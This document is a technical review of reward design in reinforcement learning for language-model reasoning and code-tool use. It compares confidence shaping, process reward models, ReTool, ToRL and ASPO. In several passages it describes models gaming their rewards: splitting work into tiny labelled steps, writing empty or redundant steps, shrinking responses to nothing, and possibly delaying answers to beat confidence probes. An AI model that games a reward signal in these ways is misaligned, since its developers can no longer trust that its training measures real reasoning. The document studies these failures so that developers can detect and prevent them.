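| AIME 2025, Pass@64 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7% | 43.3% | 1.0 |

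The 42-point gain on hard Countdown is far larger than any other, and a weak baseline probably explains much of it. With 128 attempts per problem, the GRPO model solved only 24.0%, compared with 81.2% for the model trained with shaping. The GRPO model gained so little from the 127 extra attempts because its attempts were nearly all alike. An appendix to the paper reports about 30% for the same baseline, not 19.1%, so its accuracy may also vary between runs or checkpoints. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show how often plain GRPO loses this much variety.

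The coefficient is also surprisingly small. With η = 0.01, an even rise adds 0.007 to advantages that are often around 1. Gai and colleagues chose a low value to avoid penalising the model too heavily early in training. Such a small term could still matter on problems where all eight rollouts fail, because there it provides the only reward signal.

To test whether the gain came from partial credit for wrong rollouts, the researchers applied the term to correct rollouts only. Accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24.0 points over GRPO. Partial credit therefore seems to account for less than half of the improvement, with the rest coming from favouring correct rollouts that reached the answer gradually.

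The mathematics results are more modest. On AIME, the improvement from 36.7% to 43.3% means the model solved 13 of 30 problems instead of 11. On HMMT, another 30-problem competition, Pass@64 rose from 10.0% to 16.7% (from 3 problems to 5), but the researchers had used HMMT to choose which checkpoint to evaluate. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is more reliable because it comes from 500 held-out problems. The model trained with shaping did about as well with 8 attempts (45.2%) as the GRPO model did with 16 (44.9%), and it was still ahead at 512 attempts (61.3% to 59.1%).

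The reasoning also contained fewer flaws. On hard Countdown, the share of samples with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. However, the auditing program flags any final equation that misses the target, so this figure had to fall as accuracy rose. Among correct answers, the share fell from 23.5% to 9.2% on hard Countdown, from 11.2% to 3.1% on easy Countdown, and from 58.3% to 43.4% on SciQA with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. This is the best evidence that the method improves the reasoning as well as the answers.

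### Why hard problems might benefit most

Gai and colleagues found that hard problems made premature confidence worse in their GRPO runs, even though guessing early rarely works on such problems. They explain this result with two quantities.

Reasoning utility is the accuracy a model gains on a task by building up to its answer instead of committing early. It is estimated by comparing the accuracy of a model trained with η = +1 to that of a model trained with η = −1, which rewards early commitment. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model builds up to its answers before training has changed it much. It is estimated from the confidence trajectories of an early checkpoint.

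GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. A hard problem may require careful reasoning, but if the model almost never produces any, GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. As Countdown gets harder, the accessibility of careful reasoning (how often the model samples it) keeps falling. Its utility (how much it improves the model's chance of success) rises at first, then shrinks at the hardest settings because the model fails with or without it.

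The evidence for this account consists of two comparisons, each between a different pair of Countdown tasks. The model ended up less prematurely confident on the task with higher accessibility when the pair had similar utility, and on the task with higher utility when the pair had similar accessibility.

The estimate of utility is also questionable. Setting η to −1 subtracts 0.70 from every rollout that progresses evenly from not knowing the answer to getting it right. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, the advantage of such a rollout falls from +0.38 to −0.32, so training discourages a correct answer. This may account for part of the measured gap. The coefficient is 100 times as large as the one that worked on hard Countdown.

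Gai and colleagues also argue that larger models need the method more. Before any reinforcement learning, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models had a higher share of prematurely confident chains on chemistry questions than the 1.7-billion-parameter model. But this may be because larger models know more of the answers, as in Boppana and colleagues' tests on recall questions. The gains on SciQA also didn't rise steadily with model size. They were 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

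### The cost of probing and the risk of withheld answers

Six checkpoints with ten samples each require 60 short completions per rollout, or 480 for a group of eight. Gai and colleagues sampled this way only on Countdown. For mathematics and science, they read the probability of the correct answer directly from the model's output at each checkpoint, which takes six passes through the network and no sampling. This method suits multiple-choice letters and short boxed answers, but it would work badly on Countdown, where many different equations can be correct.

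The method also requires the correct answer. Training that already uses an outcome reward has this answer available, but problems without an answer key are ruled out. Comparing forced answers with the model's own final answer would remove the need for a key, but it would also reward any late change of answer, including a change from right to wrong.

A model could in principle learn to withhold its answer until later in the chain. The training update covers only the tokens of the rollout, so it never directly rewards a bad reply to a probe. The first probe comes before any reasoning, so it is the same for every rollout of a problem and can't favour one over another. But the other probes depend on what the model has written. A model that can solve a problem in the first fifth of its chain earns +0.50 if it does so, but +0.90 if it opens with remarks that reveal nothing about the solution and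 reaches the solution near the middle. A model that finds the answer only in the last fifth can get the same increase by adding text afterwards.

Gai and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and there is some evidence against it: after training, the model's reasoning has fewer flaws and it acknowledges misleading hints more often. But a model that started slowly and reasoned soundly would also pass both checks. A better test is to force answers after a fixed number of tokens, such as 500, before and after training. If accuracy at that point falls but final accuracy doesn't, the model has learned to delay.

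### Meta reinforcement fine-tuning

Qu and colleagues reward progress in a different way. In their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, an episode is a stretch of reasoning between words such as "Wait". The progress made by an episode is

(accuracy of answers forced after it) − (accuracy of answers forced before it)

If accuracy goes from 10% to 40%, then to 30%, then to 90%, progress in the three episodes is +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6. These add up to 0.8, the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy. A single reward for the chain's total progress would therefore not depend on the accuracies in between.

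Their reinforcement learning version avoids this problem by sampling. The model reasons for a random number of episodes and stops. From that point, half of a new group of rollouts must answer immediately and the other half continue reasoning. The algorithm normalises the rewards of both halves together. Suppose one of four immediate answers is right and three of four continued ones are. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. On average the immediate answers get −0.5 and the continued ones get +0.5, so the model learns to continue from points like this one. If both halves do equally well, training favours neither.

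The underlying goal is to minimise cumulative regret, the gap between the model's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy, added up over the chain. This conflicts with progressive confidence shaping. If the best achievable accuracy is perfect, a rollout that solves the problem in the first fifth of the chain has a total regret of 1 over the six checkpoints, while one that solves it near the middle has a regret of 3, so the early solution is better. But Gai and colleagues' weights give the early solution +0.50 and the later one +0.90. Minimising regret seems the better goal when early answers are well founded, because it doesn't discourage a model from using what it knows. The case for Gai and colleagues' weights depends on early confidence being a sign of bad reasoning, which is more plausible on some tasks than on others.

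In tests, meta reinforcement fine-tuning helped a little. These are average scores over five mathematics benchmarks for two 1.5-billion-parameter models:

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with a length penalty | Meta reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | not given | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues accurately describe this as two to three times the improvement from GRPO, but the actual differences are 0.9 and 1.1 points. The gain in efficiency is more impressive, since a model trained with GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. In the DeepScaleR runs, response length stayed around 5,000 tokens under both methods, so the better score didn't come from longer responses.

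Training takes more compute because of the extra sampling. Qu and colleagues expect their method to outperform GRPO even with the same total compute, but they leave that comparison to future work.

### Rewarding gains in the probability of the answer

Accuracy over a few forced answers is coarse and often doesn't change from one step to the next. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step by the change in accuracy and finds that the reward is zero at most positions, because the model usually needs several steps before it can reach the answer. When a step doesn't change accuracy, the method looks a limited number of steps ahead. If accuracy changes within those steps, the earlier step gets a discounted share of the reward.

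Li and colleagues use a finer measure, the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the correct answer. Call this ℓₖ after step k. The step's reward is

Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

Suppose ℓ starts at −3.0 and is −2.5, −2.8, −1.0 and −1.0 after each of four steps. The steps earn 0.5, 0, 1.5 and 0. The third step earns 1.5 rather than 1.8 because the model gets no credit for regaining the 0.3 it lost in the second step. Without that rule, it could earn more by repeatedly becoming less sure and then surer again.

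There is good evidence that this score identifies useful steps. Li and colleagues took 570 correct chains, deleted one step from each, and let the model continue from there. Deleting a high-scoring step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-scoring one. They matched the steps by position and length, so neither explains the difference.

A useful measure of progress can still be a poor reward on its own. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on step rewards without an outcome reward cut its average response from 9,988 tokens to 5,205, but average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 42.3% to 40.9%. The likely reason is normalisation. Most steps earn nothing and so score below the average, and a long run of them adds up to a negative advantage, even though some probably laid the groundwork for a later gain. With the outcome reward added back,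 accuracy rose to 45.7% and the average response was 6,613 tokens. Training with the combined reward therefore still shortens reasoning, which suits a model that reasons at needless length but not one that already answers too soon.

*P2S* (2026) gives later steps more weight when it averages the step rewards. The model therefore gets a "grace period" in which to analyse the problem and correct early mistakes with little loss of reward. Like Gai and colleagues' weights, its weights assume that the early part of a chain should be exploratory, so they also give less credit for solving a problem quickly.

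### When a second model scores the steps

All these methods measure progress by whether the model can reach the right answer, so they can reward a step that is helpful but unsound. Process reward models score steps for soundness instead, but they are open to reward hacking.

#### More steps with less in them

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learned to think about a problem without ever solving it. They trace this failure to the usual practice of giving each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. In one training example, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking, which scored well, and then six steps of solution that contained errors. Summing the scores made the thinking more likely and the faulty solution less likely.

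They replace the sum with the minimum. Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.3:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

When credit is the minimum of the process rewards, adding pleasant but empty steps can't raise it. Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum matched the performance of outcome rewards in 30% as many steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also used checked answers for 10% of its training problems, averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

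Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step favours short responses, because each further step can lower the minimum but can't raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw several kinds of reward hacking, including responses with one step or none. Their remedy includes changing the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the rewards.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the process reward model only to find the first mistake in a wrong rollout. The tokens before the mistake receive half the reward of a correct answer, and the tokens after it receive none. They reward the earlier tokens because many wrong rollouts start well; 88% of those they examined had at least one correct step before the first error. On 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, 32 fresh attempts all failed, but the model found a solution when it continued from the correct opening steps of a failed attempt. That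 comparison favours the openings, though, because the model got 32 tries from each opening and each problem could have up to 32 openings.

At first, the reward caused step inflation. The program recognised steps by labels such as "Step 4", and the model learned to divide its work into many tiny steps. For example, a 100-token step with an error in its last line earns nothing. If the model splits the same reasoning into five 20-token steps, the first four count as correct and their 80 tokens earn the reward.

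The fix was to withhold the reward from the last part of the correct opening, with that part set to the length of the problem statement. Most of the new small steps fall there, so splitting steps no longer earns extra reward. With the fix, the average score over eight benchmarks was 35.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 33.7% for GRPO. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it was 38.0%, compared with 36.6%. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on the step labels and that the length of the unrewarded part may not suit other settings.

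Steps can also be true but useless. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for sentences supported by a source passage, and the models began to write supported sentences that added no information. The researchers therefore added a penalty for sentences that keep returning to the same earlier point. Removing this penalty from the full method lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer score only from 62.3 to 61.1. Removing a separate penalty on repeated phrases lowered the score to 54.7, so outright repetition was the bigger problem.

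Rewarding the number of steps doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audited a model trained with a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On GSM8K, the model wrote about six lines on average, and correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a higher share of lines containing arithmetic. But the bonus didn't grow after three lines, so the model had no reason to pad beyond that.

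#### Responses that shrink to nothing

Process rewards can also push a model to stop too early. Ding, Lv and colleagues (*PRPO*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with process rewards alone, and its responses grew shorter until it produced only short, meaningless strings. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports that in other studies of mathematical reasoning, models trained with process rewards produced either many correct but unnecessary steps or extremely few steps, with no gain in accuracy.

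Ding and colleagues hypothesize that responses shrink because stopping early avoids an accumulated penalty. The algorithm subtracts the average score, so text that scores below average gets a negative advantage even if the model needs it to reach a good later step. Suppose ten early tokens average 0.2 below the mean and the next one is 0.8 above it. The early tokens contribute −2.0 in total and the late one only +0.8, so training makes the whole sequence less likely, including the good part. This hypothesis fits the step-only result from Li and colleagues, where responses also became shorter although the scores came from answer probabilities.

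They fix this by adding each rollout's outcome reward, minus the group average, to the advantage of every token. Process scores run from 0 to 1, and the algorithm normalises them by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.289, so a segment with a score of 0.3 gets −0.69. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the outcome adds 0.75 to that segment in a correct rollout, for a total of +0.06, and subtracts 0.25 in a wrong one, for a total of −0.94. Weak but necessary steps can therefore avoid a penalty when they lead to a right answer.

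On MATH, the method scored 64.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. But Cheng and colleagues' minimum-based method scored 64.2% in the same test, and adding the average step score to the outcome reward scored 64.0%. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried that average on three Qwen3 models and found it worse than GRPO on all of them. So a developer can't assume that a process reward model will help, even when it is combined with an outcome reward.

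The computing requirements differ just as much. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter process reward model made each training step take about 1.1 times as long. In Ding and colleagues' set-up, the same process reward model raised the time per step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds and needed eight dedicated GPUs.

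## Training a model to run code while it reasons

The rewards described so far treat deliberation as text, and many measure it in tokens. That measure becomes unreliable once a model can run code.

In the earlier example of a short loop over ten million cases, writing out the search at ten tokens per case would take 100 million tokens. A model limited to 16,384 tokens would get through about 1,600 cases. Lin and Xu make the same comparison for systems of equations. One library call can solve 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, while the length of a written solution grows at least with the square of the number of equations. The program must return a short output, because that output also takes up space in the context window.

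A length reward can then penalise the more thorough rollouts. Under Length-Incentivized Exploration, a wrong answer loses reward for each token it falls short of its target length. A model that searched every case with a loop and then misread the output would lose more reward than one that checked 1,000 cases by hand and guessed, because the loop uses fewer tokens.

An example from Feng and colleagues shows how an incomplete search can lead to a wrong answer. The problem asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The model, working in prose, chose 5,624, which has the property but isn't the largest. After training with code, it wrote a search and found 5,694. A program that counts down from 9,999 finds this number in 4,306 checks.

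### ReTool

Feng and colleagues published their method, ReTool, in April 2025. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on examples. To make these, they collected written solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model replace the hand calculations with code and its output. They told the model to leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, including failed attempts, and kept only the rewritten solutions with the right format and answer. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, which reuses these examples, reports 2,000 of them.

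The next stage was reinforcement learning with PPO, using the outcome reward and masked sandbox output described earlier. The prompt required each program to be a complete script.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 26.7% | not given |
| Taught with code examples only | 0 | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only training | 1,080 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
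| ReTool | 400 | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Training on the code examples alone raised the model's AIME 2024 score to that of the text-only model. Reinforcement learning then added 26 points. The comparison is reasonably fair because the text-only model also learned from written examples first.

During reinforcement learning, the average response length dropped sharply and then rose gently, falling overall from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, even as the model used more code. By the end, about 98% of its responses contained code, the programs were nearly five times as long, and the first one came earlier in the response. Code probably doesn't explain all of the shortening, since outcome rewards also shortened responses in several of the text-only runs described earlier.

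The model also corrected its own programs. In one problem, it had to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which a greedy choice of coins uses the fewest coins. Its program called a function it had defined in an earlier script, and the sandbox returned an error. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and fixed the program.

Feng and colleagues call this an "aha moment", because their examples did not explicitly teach the model to repair code. But the examples kept failed attempts, so the model had seen reasoning that recovers from a mistake. The model also did not always repair its code. The last program nearly always ran without an error in correct responses, but did so less and less often in wrong responses as training went on. The problems the model still got wrong late in training were presumably harder, which may explain some of the decline.

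### ToRL

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) left out the worked examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base models. Their prompt asked the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs" and to put the answer in a box. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and a reward of +1 or −1. When a program failed, the software returned only the last line of the error message, omitting irrelevant file paths. They too excluded the sandbox's output from the loss.

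The 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points more than a model trained the same way without tools. The difference is about four problems out of 30, with each problem answered once. In the first 100 training steps, the share of responses with code rose from 40% to 80%. Because the model already wrote code in 40% of its responses at the start, the outcome reward had plenty of code use to reinforce.

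Li, Zou and Liu also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward of any response whose code failed to run. The penalty did not improve the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They suspect that it encouraged the model to write very simple programs, which rarely fail to run but also rarely solve the problem.

By default, the model could make only one tool call per response, and the software ignored any others. Allowing two calls raised average accuracy by about 2 points. But tool calls slow training, because GPUs sit idle while programs run. A training step took 118 seconds without tools, 237 with one call allowed and 288 with two.

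These times also affect how much time ReTool saves by training for 400 steps rather than the 1,080 needed without tools. If a step with tools takes twice as long, 400 of them take as long as 800 without tools, and the saving falls from 63% to 26%. The true saving could be larger than 26%, since Feng and colleagues ran their sandboxes in parallel to avoid such delays.

### Whether tools bring new problems within reach

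Lin and Xu argued in August 2025 that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach, rather than only making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They build on an earlier theorem, the "invisible leash", which holds that reinforcement learning can't produce a solution that the starting model gave zero probability. Since language models give almost every text some tiny probability, Lin and Xu count a solution as reachable only if its probability is at least a threshold ε.

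Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose a solution must include the oracle's output. A model with access to the oracle can look the string up, while a model without it has to guess. If the two models are otherwise identical,

probability without the tool = probability with the tool × 2⁻ᵐ

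With m = 256, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. So for any solution that the tool model finds with reasonable probability, there is a threshold that the tool model meets and the text model does not.

The proof is sound on this point, but it has little bearing on mathematics problems. A random oracle's output cannot be worked out by reasoning, whereas the answer to a competition problem follows from its statement. A text model may therefore be able to reason its way to the same answer that a tool model computes.

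The other half of the claim is that a model with a tool can still find every solution it could find without one. Lin and Xu argue that this holds because the model can always choose not to use the tool. This is true of the best possible policy, but a trained model may use the tool when it shouldn't, or reason worse because the tool is available.

Their practical argument is that for any token budget, some searches fit only as programs. This shows that some methods are out of reach in prose, but the problems may still be solvable in prose by other methods. Adding the numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time would overflow any context window, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only one line. Tools should therefore help most on problems that have no such shortcut, or have one the model is unlikely to find.

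#### The experiment

Lin and Xu tested this by training Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They compared it with a text-only model on Pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. Each entry below gives the tool model's score first.

| Attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 512 hard Omni-MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% vs 63.3% | 68.4% vs 51.8% | 51.3% vs 35.9% |
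| 16 | 90.2% vs 83.1% | 91.2% vs 76.1% | 72.3% vs 55.7% |
| 256 | 96.7% vs 90.0% | 96.7% vs 86.7% | 82.0% vs 68.4% |

The text model narrowed the gap on AIME as the number of attempts grew, but it was still 13.7 points behind on the Omni-MATH problems after 256 attempts. This suggests that tools do more than make the model more reliable, since more attempts should otherwise let the text model catch up. With tools, the model solved 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems (about 79) that the text model did not, but it failed on 1.8% (about 9) that the text model solved. These failures may be partly chance, since a problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts could easily go unsolved in a second run.

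The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the tool model had been trained with reinforcement learning, while the text model in this test appears to be the ordinary Qwen3-8B. This difference probably inflates the gap at one attempt. It matters less at 256 attempts if, as earlier studies suggest, text-only reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at problems it could already solve. The text model may also have run out of tokens on some of the 79 problems, in which case a higher token limit would reduce the gain.

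Lin and Xu also tested whether the gain came only from problems that suit a program. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far standard computation could solve each problem. Even on the problems rated least computational, the tool model was about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts. This is surprising, but the difference in training could explain some of the lead, especially on problems where code is of little use.

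### What models use code for

In Lin and Xu's examples, the model used code in three ways.

- **Turning an insight into a search.** One problem concerns polygons inscribed in a circle, with m sides of one length and n of another, and asks how many pairs (m, n) up to 100 are possible. The model derived an equation in one unknown, then had a program test all 10,000 pairs for a solution. It counted 940.
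- **Exploring and checking guesses.** Asked for the largest constant with a certain property, the model guessed √3 from a simple case. It used short programs to compute the roots of several other polynomials, found nothing that contradicted the guess, and went on to an algebraic argument.
- **Handing over a calculation.** In a geometry problem, the model worked out a route to the answer with coordinates and left the arithmetic to Python.

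The polygon program looked for solutions by checking whether an expression changed sign between two points. It would miss any pair for which the expression crossed zero twice in between. A short program can contain an unchecked mathematical assumption, so exact arithmetic doesn't make the whole argument reliable.

Feng and colleagues found that ReTool used code mainly for calculation and verification, although its uses became more varied with training. Another language model classified the code by purpose, so the differences between studies may partly reflect the model used to classify it.

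Unless training also encourages early use of code, models often leave it until the end. Lin and Xu found that their model tended to do most of its reasoning in prose and call Python for a last calculation or check. On AIME 2025, its first call came after about 4,000 tokens on average, and it ran code only 1.3 times per problem. ReTool's model learned to call code earlier under a similar outcome reward, perhaps because it had started from examples that used code throughout.

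Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, show why running code late in the reasoning can be worse than not running it at all. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was counting arrangements with Burnside's lemma, a formula that must give a whole number, and got 2420/32 = 75.625. It then put the same faulty assumptions into a program instead of looking for the mistake. The program rounded down without warning, and the model answered 75, when the right answer was 88. The code made a wrong answer look checked, much as rationalisation does in a prematurely confident chain of thought.

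Such models rarely called Python. In 400 attempts at BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking averaged 0.00 calls after rounding, and the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 0.07. Accuracy still fell when Python was available, from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger model and from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller. So giving a model a tool without training it to use the tool can lower its accuracy, even if it rarely calls the tool.

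### Stronger results in 2026

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained both models to use code throughout their reasoning. With Python, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% on AIME 2025 and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 99.2%. ReTool's 32-billion-parameter model had scored 49.3% a year earlier, but much of that difference comes from the starting models, since the smaller Qwen3 model already scored 82.5% without tools.

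Their results are also a cleaner test of Lin and Xu's claim, because they compare the same trained model with and without Python, at a limit of 80,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Original 30B model, no tools | Trained model, no tools | Trained model, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
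| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

Python added 8 to 17 points on every benchmark, so the advantage doesn't depend on a tight token limit. The APEX result comes closest to testing whether Python lets the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. The model solved some of these olympiad problems with Python, but without it failed all eight attempts at every one. Eight attempts are far fewer than the 256 Lin and Xu used, though. Training didn't make the model dependent on Python, since its scores without it were no lower than the original model's.

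#### Learning from a teacher's code

The training again began with examples, this time from a stronger model. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues compared two teachers that were almost equally accurate but used code differently. GPT-OSS-120B wrote many short snippets, averaging 137 tokens, that reused variables from earlier snippets. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs and used no code on a third of the problems. The 4-billion-parameter student that learned from GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate than the one that learned from MiniMax-M2.7. It averaged 29.3 code calls and 37,200 tokens per response, while the other student averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens.

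Short snippets work well here because the sandbox keeps variables and functions between calls. ReTool required a complete script each time, which caused the error in the coin problem.

The choice of examples affected the student in other ways:

- Selecting problems on which the teacher did much better with Python than without it raised the student's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 69.6% to 75.0%.
- Training only on examples with code reduced accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME from 54.3% to 34.1%. The student wrote programs anyway, made up their output, and often ran out of tokens. Mixing in text-only examples brought accuracy back to 49.0%.
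- Dropping examples longer than 16,000 tokens raised accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 78.3% to 82.5%.

#### Keeping reinforcement learning stable

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with only an outcome reward and no bonus for calling Python. They relied on very hard problems to make tools worth using, because a bonus is difficult to tune and can lead to reward hacking.

For the 30-billion-parameter model, the success of reinforcement learning depended on how long the student had first imitated the teacher. Training collapsed when it began after one pass through the examples. The student at that stage called Python often but with little benefit. Training also collapsed when it began after 16 passes, although that student was more accurate than the one after 8 passes, which trained successfully. The researchers attribute the second collapse to too much imitation, which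 had made the student copy the teacher's quirks. A developer who picks the most accurate checkpoint could therefore choose one that fails in later training.

Updating the model four times on each batch of rollouts also led to collapse, and updating it once prevented this. Tool output may make training more fragile because it inserts text that the model would be unlikely to write, which can lead the model to produce very improbable tokens next. Another remedy is to remove bad rollouts. According to *UnifiedPlayers* (2026), the SimpleTIR method discards those containing "void" turns, which provide no useful learning signal.

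#### Teaching habits of checking

In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) tried to improve ReTool's initial examples. They had found that strong and weak models broke problems into parts equally often, but stronger models more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backward from the goal. They added the stronger models' habits to the examples and kept the outcome reward.

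Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose by 10.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and wrong responses contained less overthinking. Two of the three models improved, but the third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than with the ordinary examples. The researchers link this to a drop in its use of words such as "wait" and "check". Qwen3-8B already reasons at length, so the new examples may have replaced reasoning patterns that worked.

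### What developers disclose

Reports on much larger models confirm that developers train reasoning and tool use together, but give fewer details about rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples and then GRPO with rewards suited to each area. It then trained a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that this model had generated. This step replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage.

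When thinking mode is on, DeepSeek's tool-use instructions require the model to write out its reasoning before any tool call. The software keeps that reasoning in the context for the rest of the conversation. The previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, kept it between tool results but deleted it whenever the user sent a new message, so the model had to work out again where it was in the task. Keeping all the reasoning is practical partly because the new model can handle a million tokens. The report's account of specialist training gives no formula for rewarding tool use, so it doesn't show whether an outcome reward is enough at this scale.

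According to Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1*, reinforcement learning for the trillion-parameter model of the same name covered verifiable reasoning, software engineering and tool use, among other areas. The accompanying technical report (Microsoft AI, 2026) plots separate runs for science and mathematics and for code-heavy agent tasks, and describes steady gains over many thousands of steps, compared with 400 for ReTool.

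Microsoft AI also argues that a model should learn its abilities itself rather than by imitating another model, because imitation is faster but makes the result harder to steer. The collapse after 16 passes through GPT-OSS-120B's examples gives this some support. But the same examples worked well after 8 passes, and the untrained Qwen3 models hardly called Python at all, so an outcome reward would have had almost no tool use to reinforce.

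## Rewarding earlier or more frequent tool calls

If a model rarely runs code, or runs it only as a last check, a developer can reward the tool calls as well as the answer. The extra reward can depend on whether the model makes a call, how early it does so, or whether the code runs without an error.

It isn't obvious that a model should call its tools more often. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), reinforcement learning cut the average number of image-tool calls per problem from about 0.63 to between 0.10 and 0.12. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), calls on Countdown rose from fewer than one per rollout to about one, and accuracy rose as well. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that thought briefly and called often did worse overall than agents that thought for longer and called less, whose calls succeeded over 70% of the time. The second group may simply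 have been better models, but the comparison gives no reason to reward calls for their own sake.

### Why a bonus for early calls failed

The timing bonus that collapsed Lin and Xu's training of Qwen3-8B gave every correct response that contained code the reward

R = 1 + δ × clip((p − mean(p)) / std(p), −c, c)

where p is the number of tokens before the first call, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group's first calls. The coefficient δ is negative, so an earlier call earns more, and c limits the size of the bonus.

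Suppose every rollout in a group is correct and the first tool calls come at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of about 1,118, the normalised advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training discourages half of the correct answers. First calls at 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens would get the same four advantages, although a 30-token difference is meaningless.

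DAPO, the algorithm that Lin and Xu used, normally discards groups in which every answer is correct. But a filter based on total reward would keep these groups, because the bonus makes their scores differ. A developer who adds any bonus should check whether the filter uses correctness or total reward.

In groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts, a penalty for late tool calls can also give a correct rollout a negative advantage. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, the average reward is about 0.875, so a correct rollout that loses more than about 0.125 for calling a tool late falls below the average.

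### Moving the bonus into the advantage

Lin and Xu's fix, which adds a capped timing term to the advantage instead, is called Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization, or ASPO. Its formula is

A = A_correct + clip(δ × (p − mean(p)) / mean(L), −k × A_correct, k × A_correct)

Here L is the length of a response, and both means cover only the correct responses that contain code. Dividing by the mean length avoids magnifying tiny differences in timing.

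If the four positions stay the same but four of eight rollouts are correct, A_correct is 1. With a mean length of 8,000 tokens, δ = −2 and k = 0.7, a first call at 1,000 tokens adds 2 × 1,500/8,000 = 0.375.

| First call (tokens) | Bonus in the reward, all rollouts correct | ASPO, four of eight correct | ASPO, all rollouts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.34 | +1.375 | 0 |
| 2,000 | +0.45 | +1.125 | 0 |
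| 3,000 | −0.45 | +0.875 | 0 |
| 4,000 | −1.34 | +0.625 | 0 |

The clip removes the timing term when every rollout is correct, as the last column shows. The term is also zero when only one correct rollout in the group contains code, because that rollout's position is the mean. ASPO therefore changes the model's timing only through problems that the model solves more than once but not every time.

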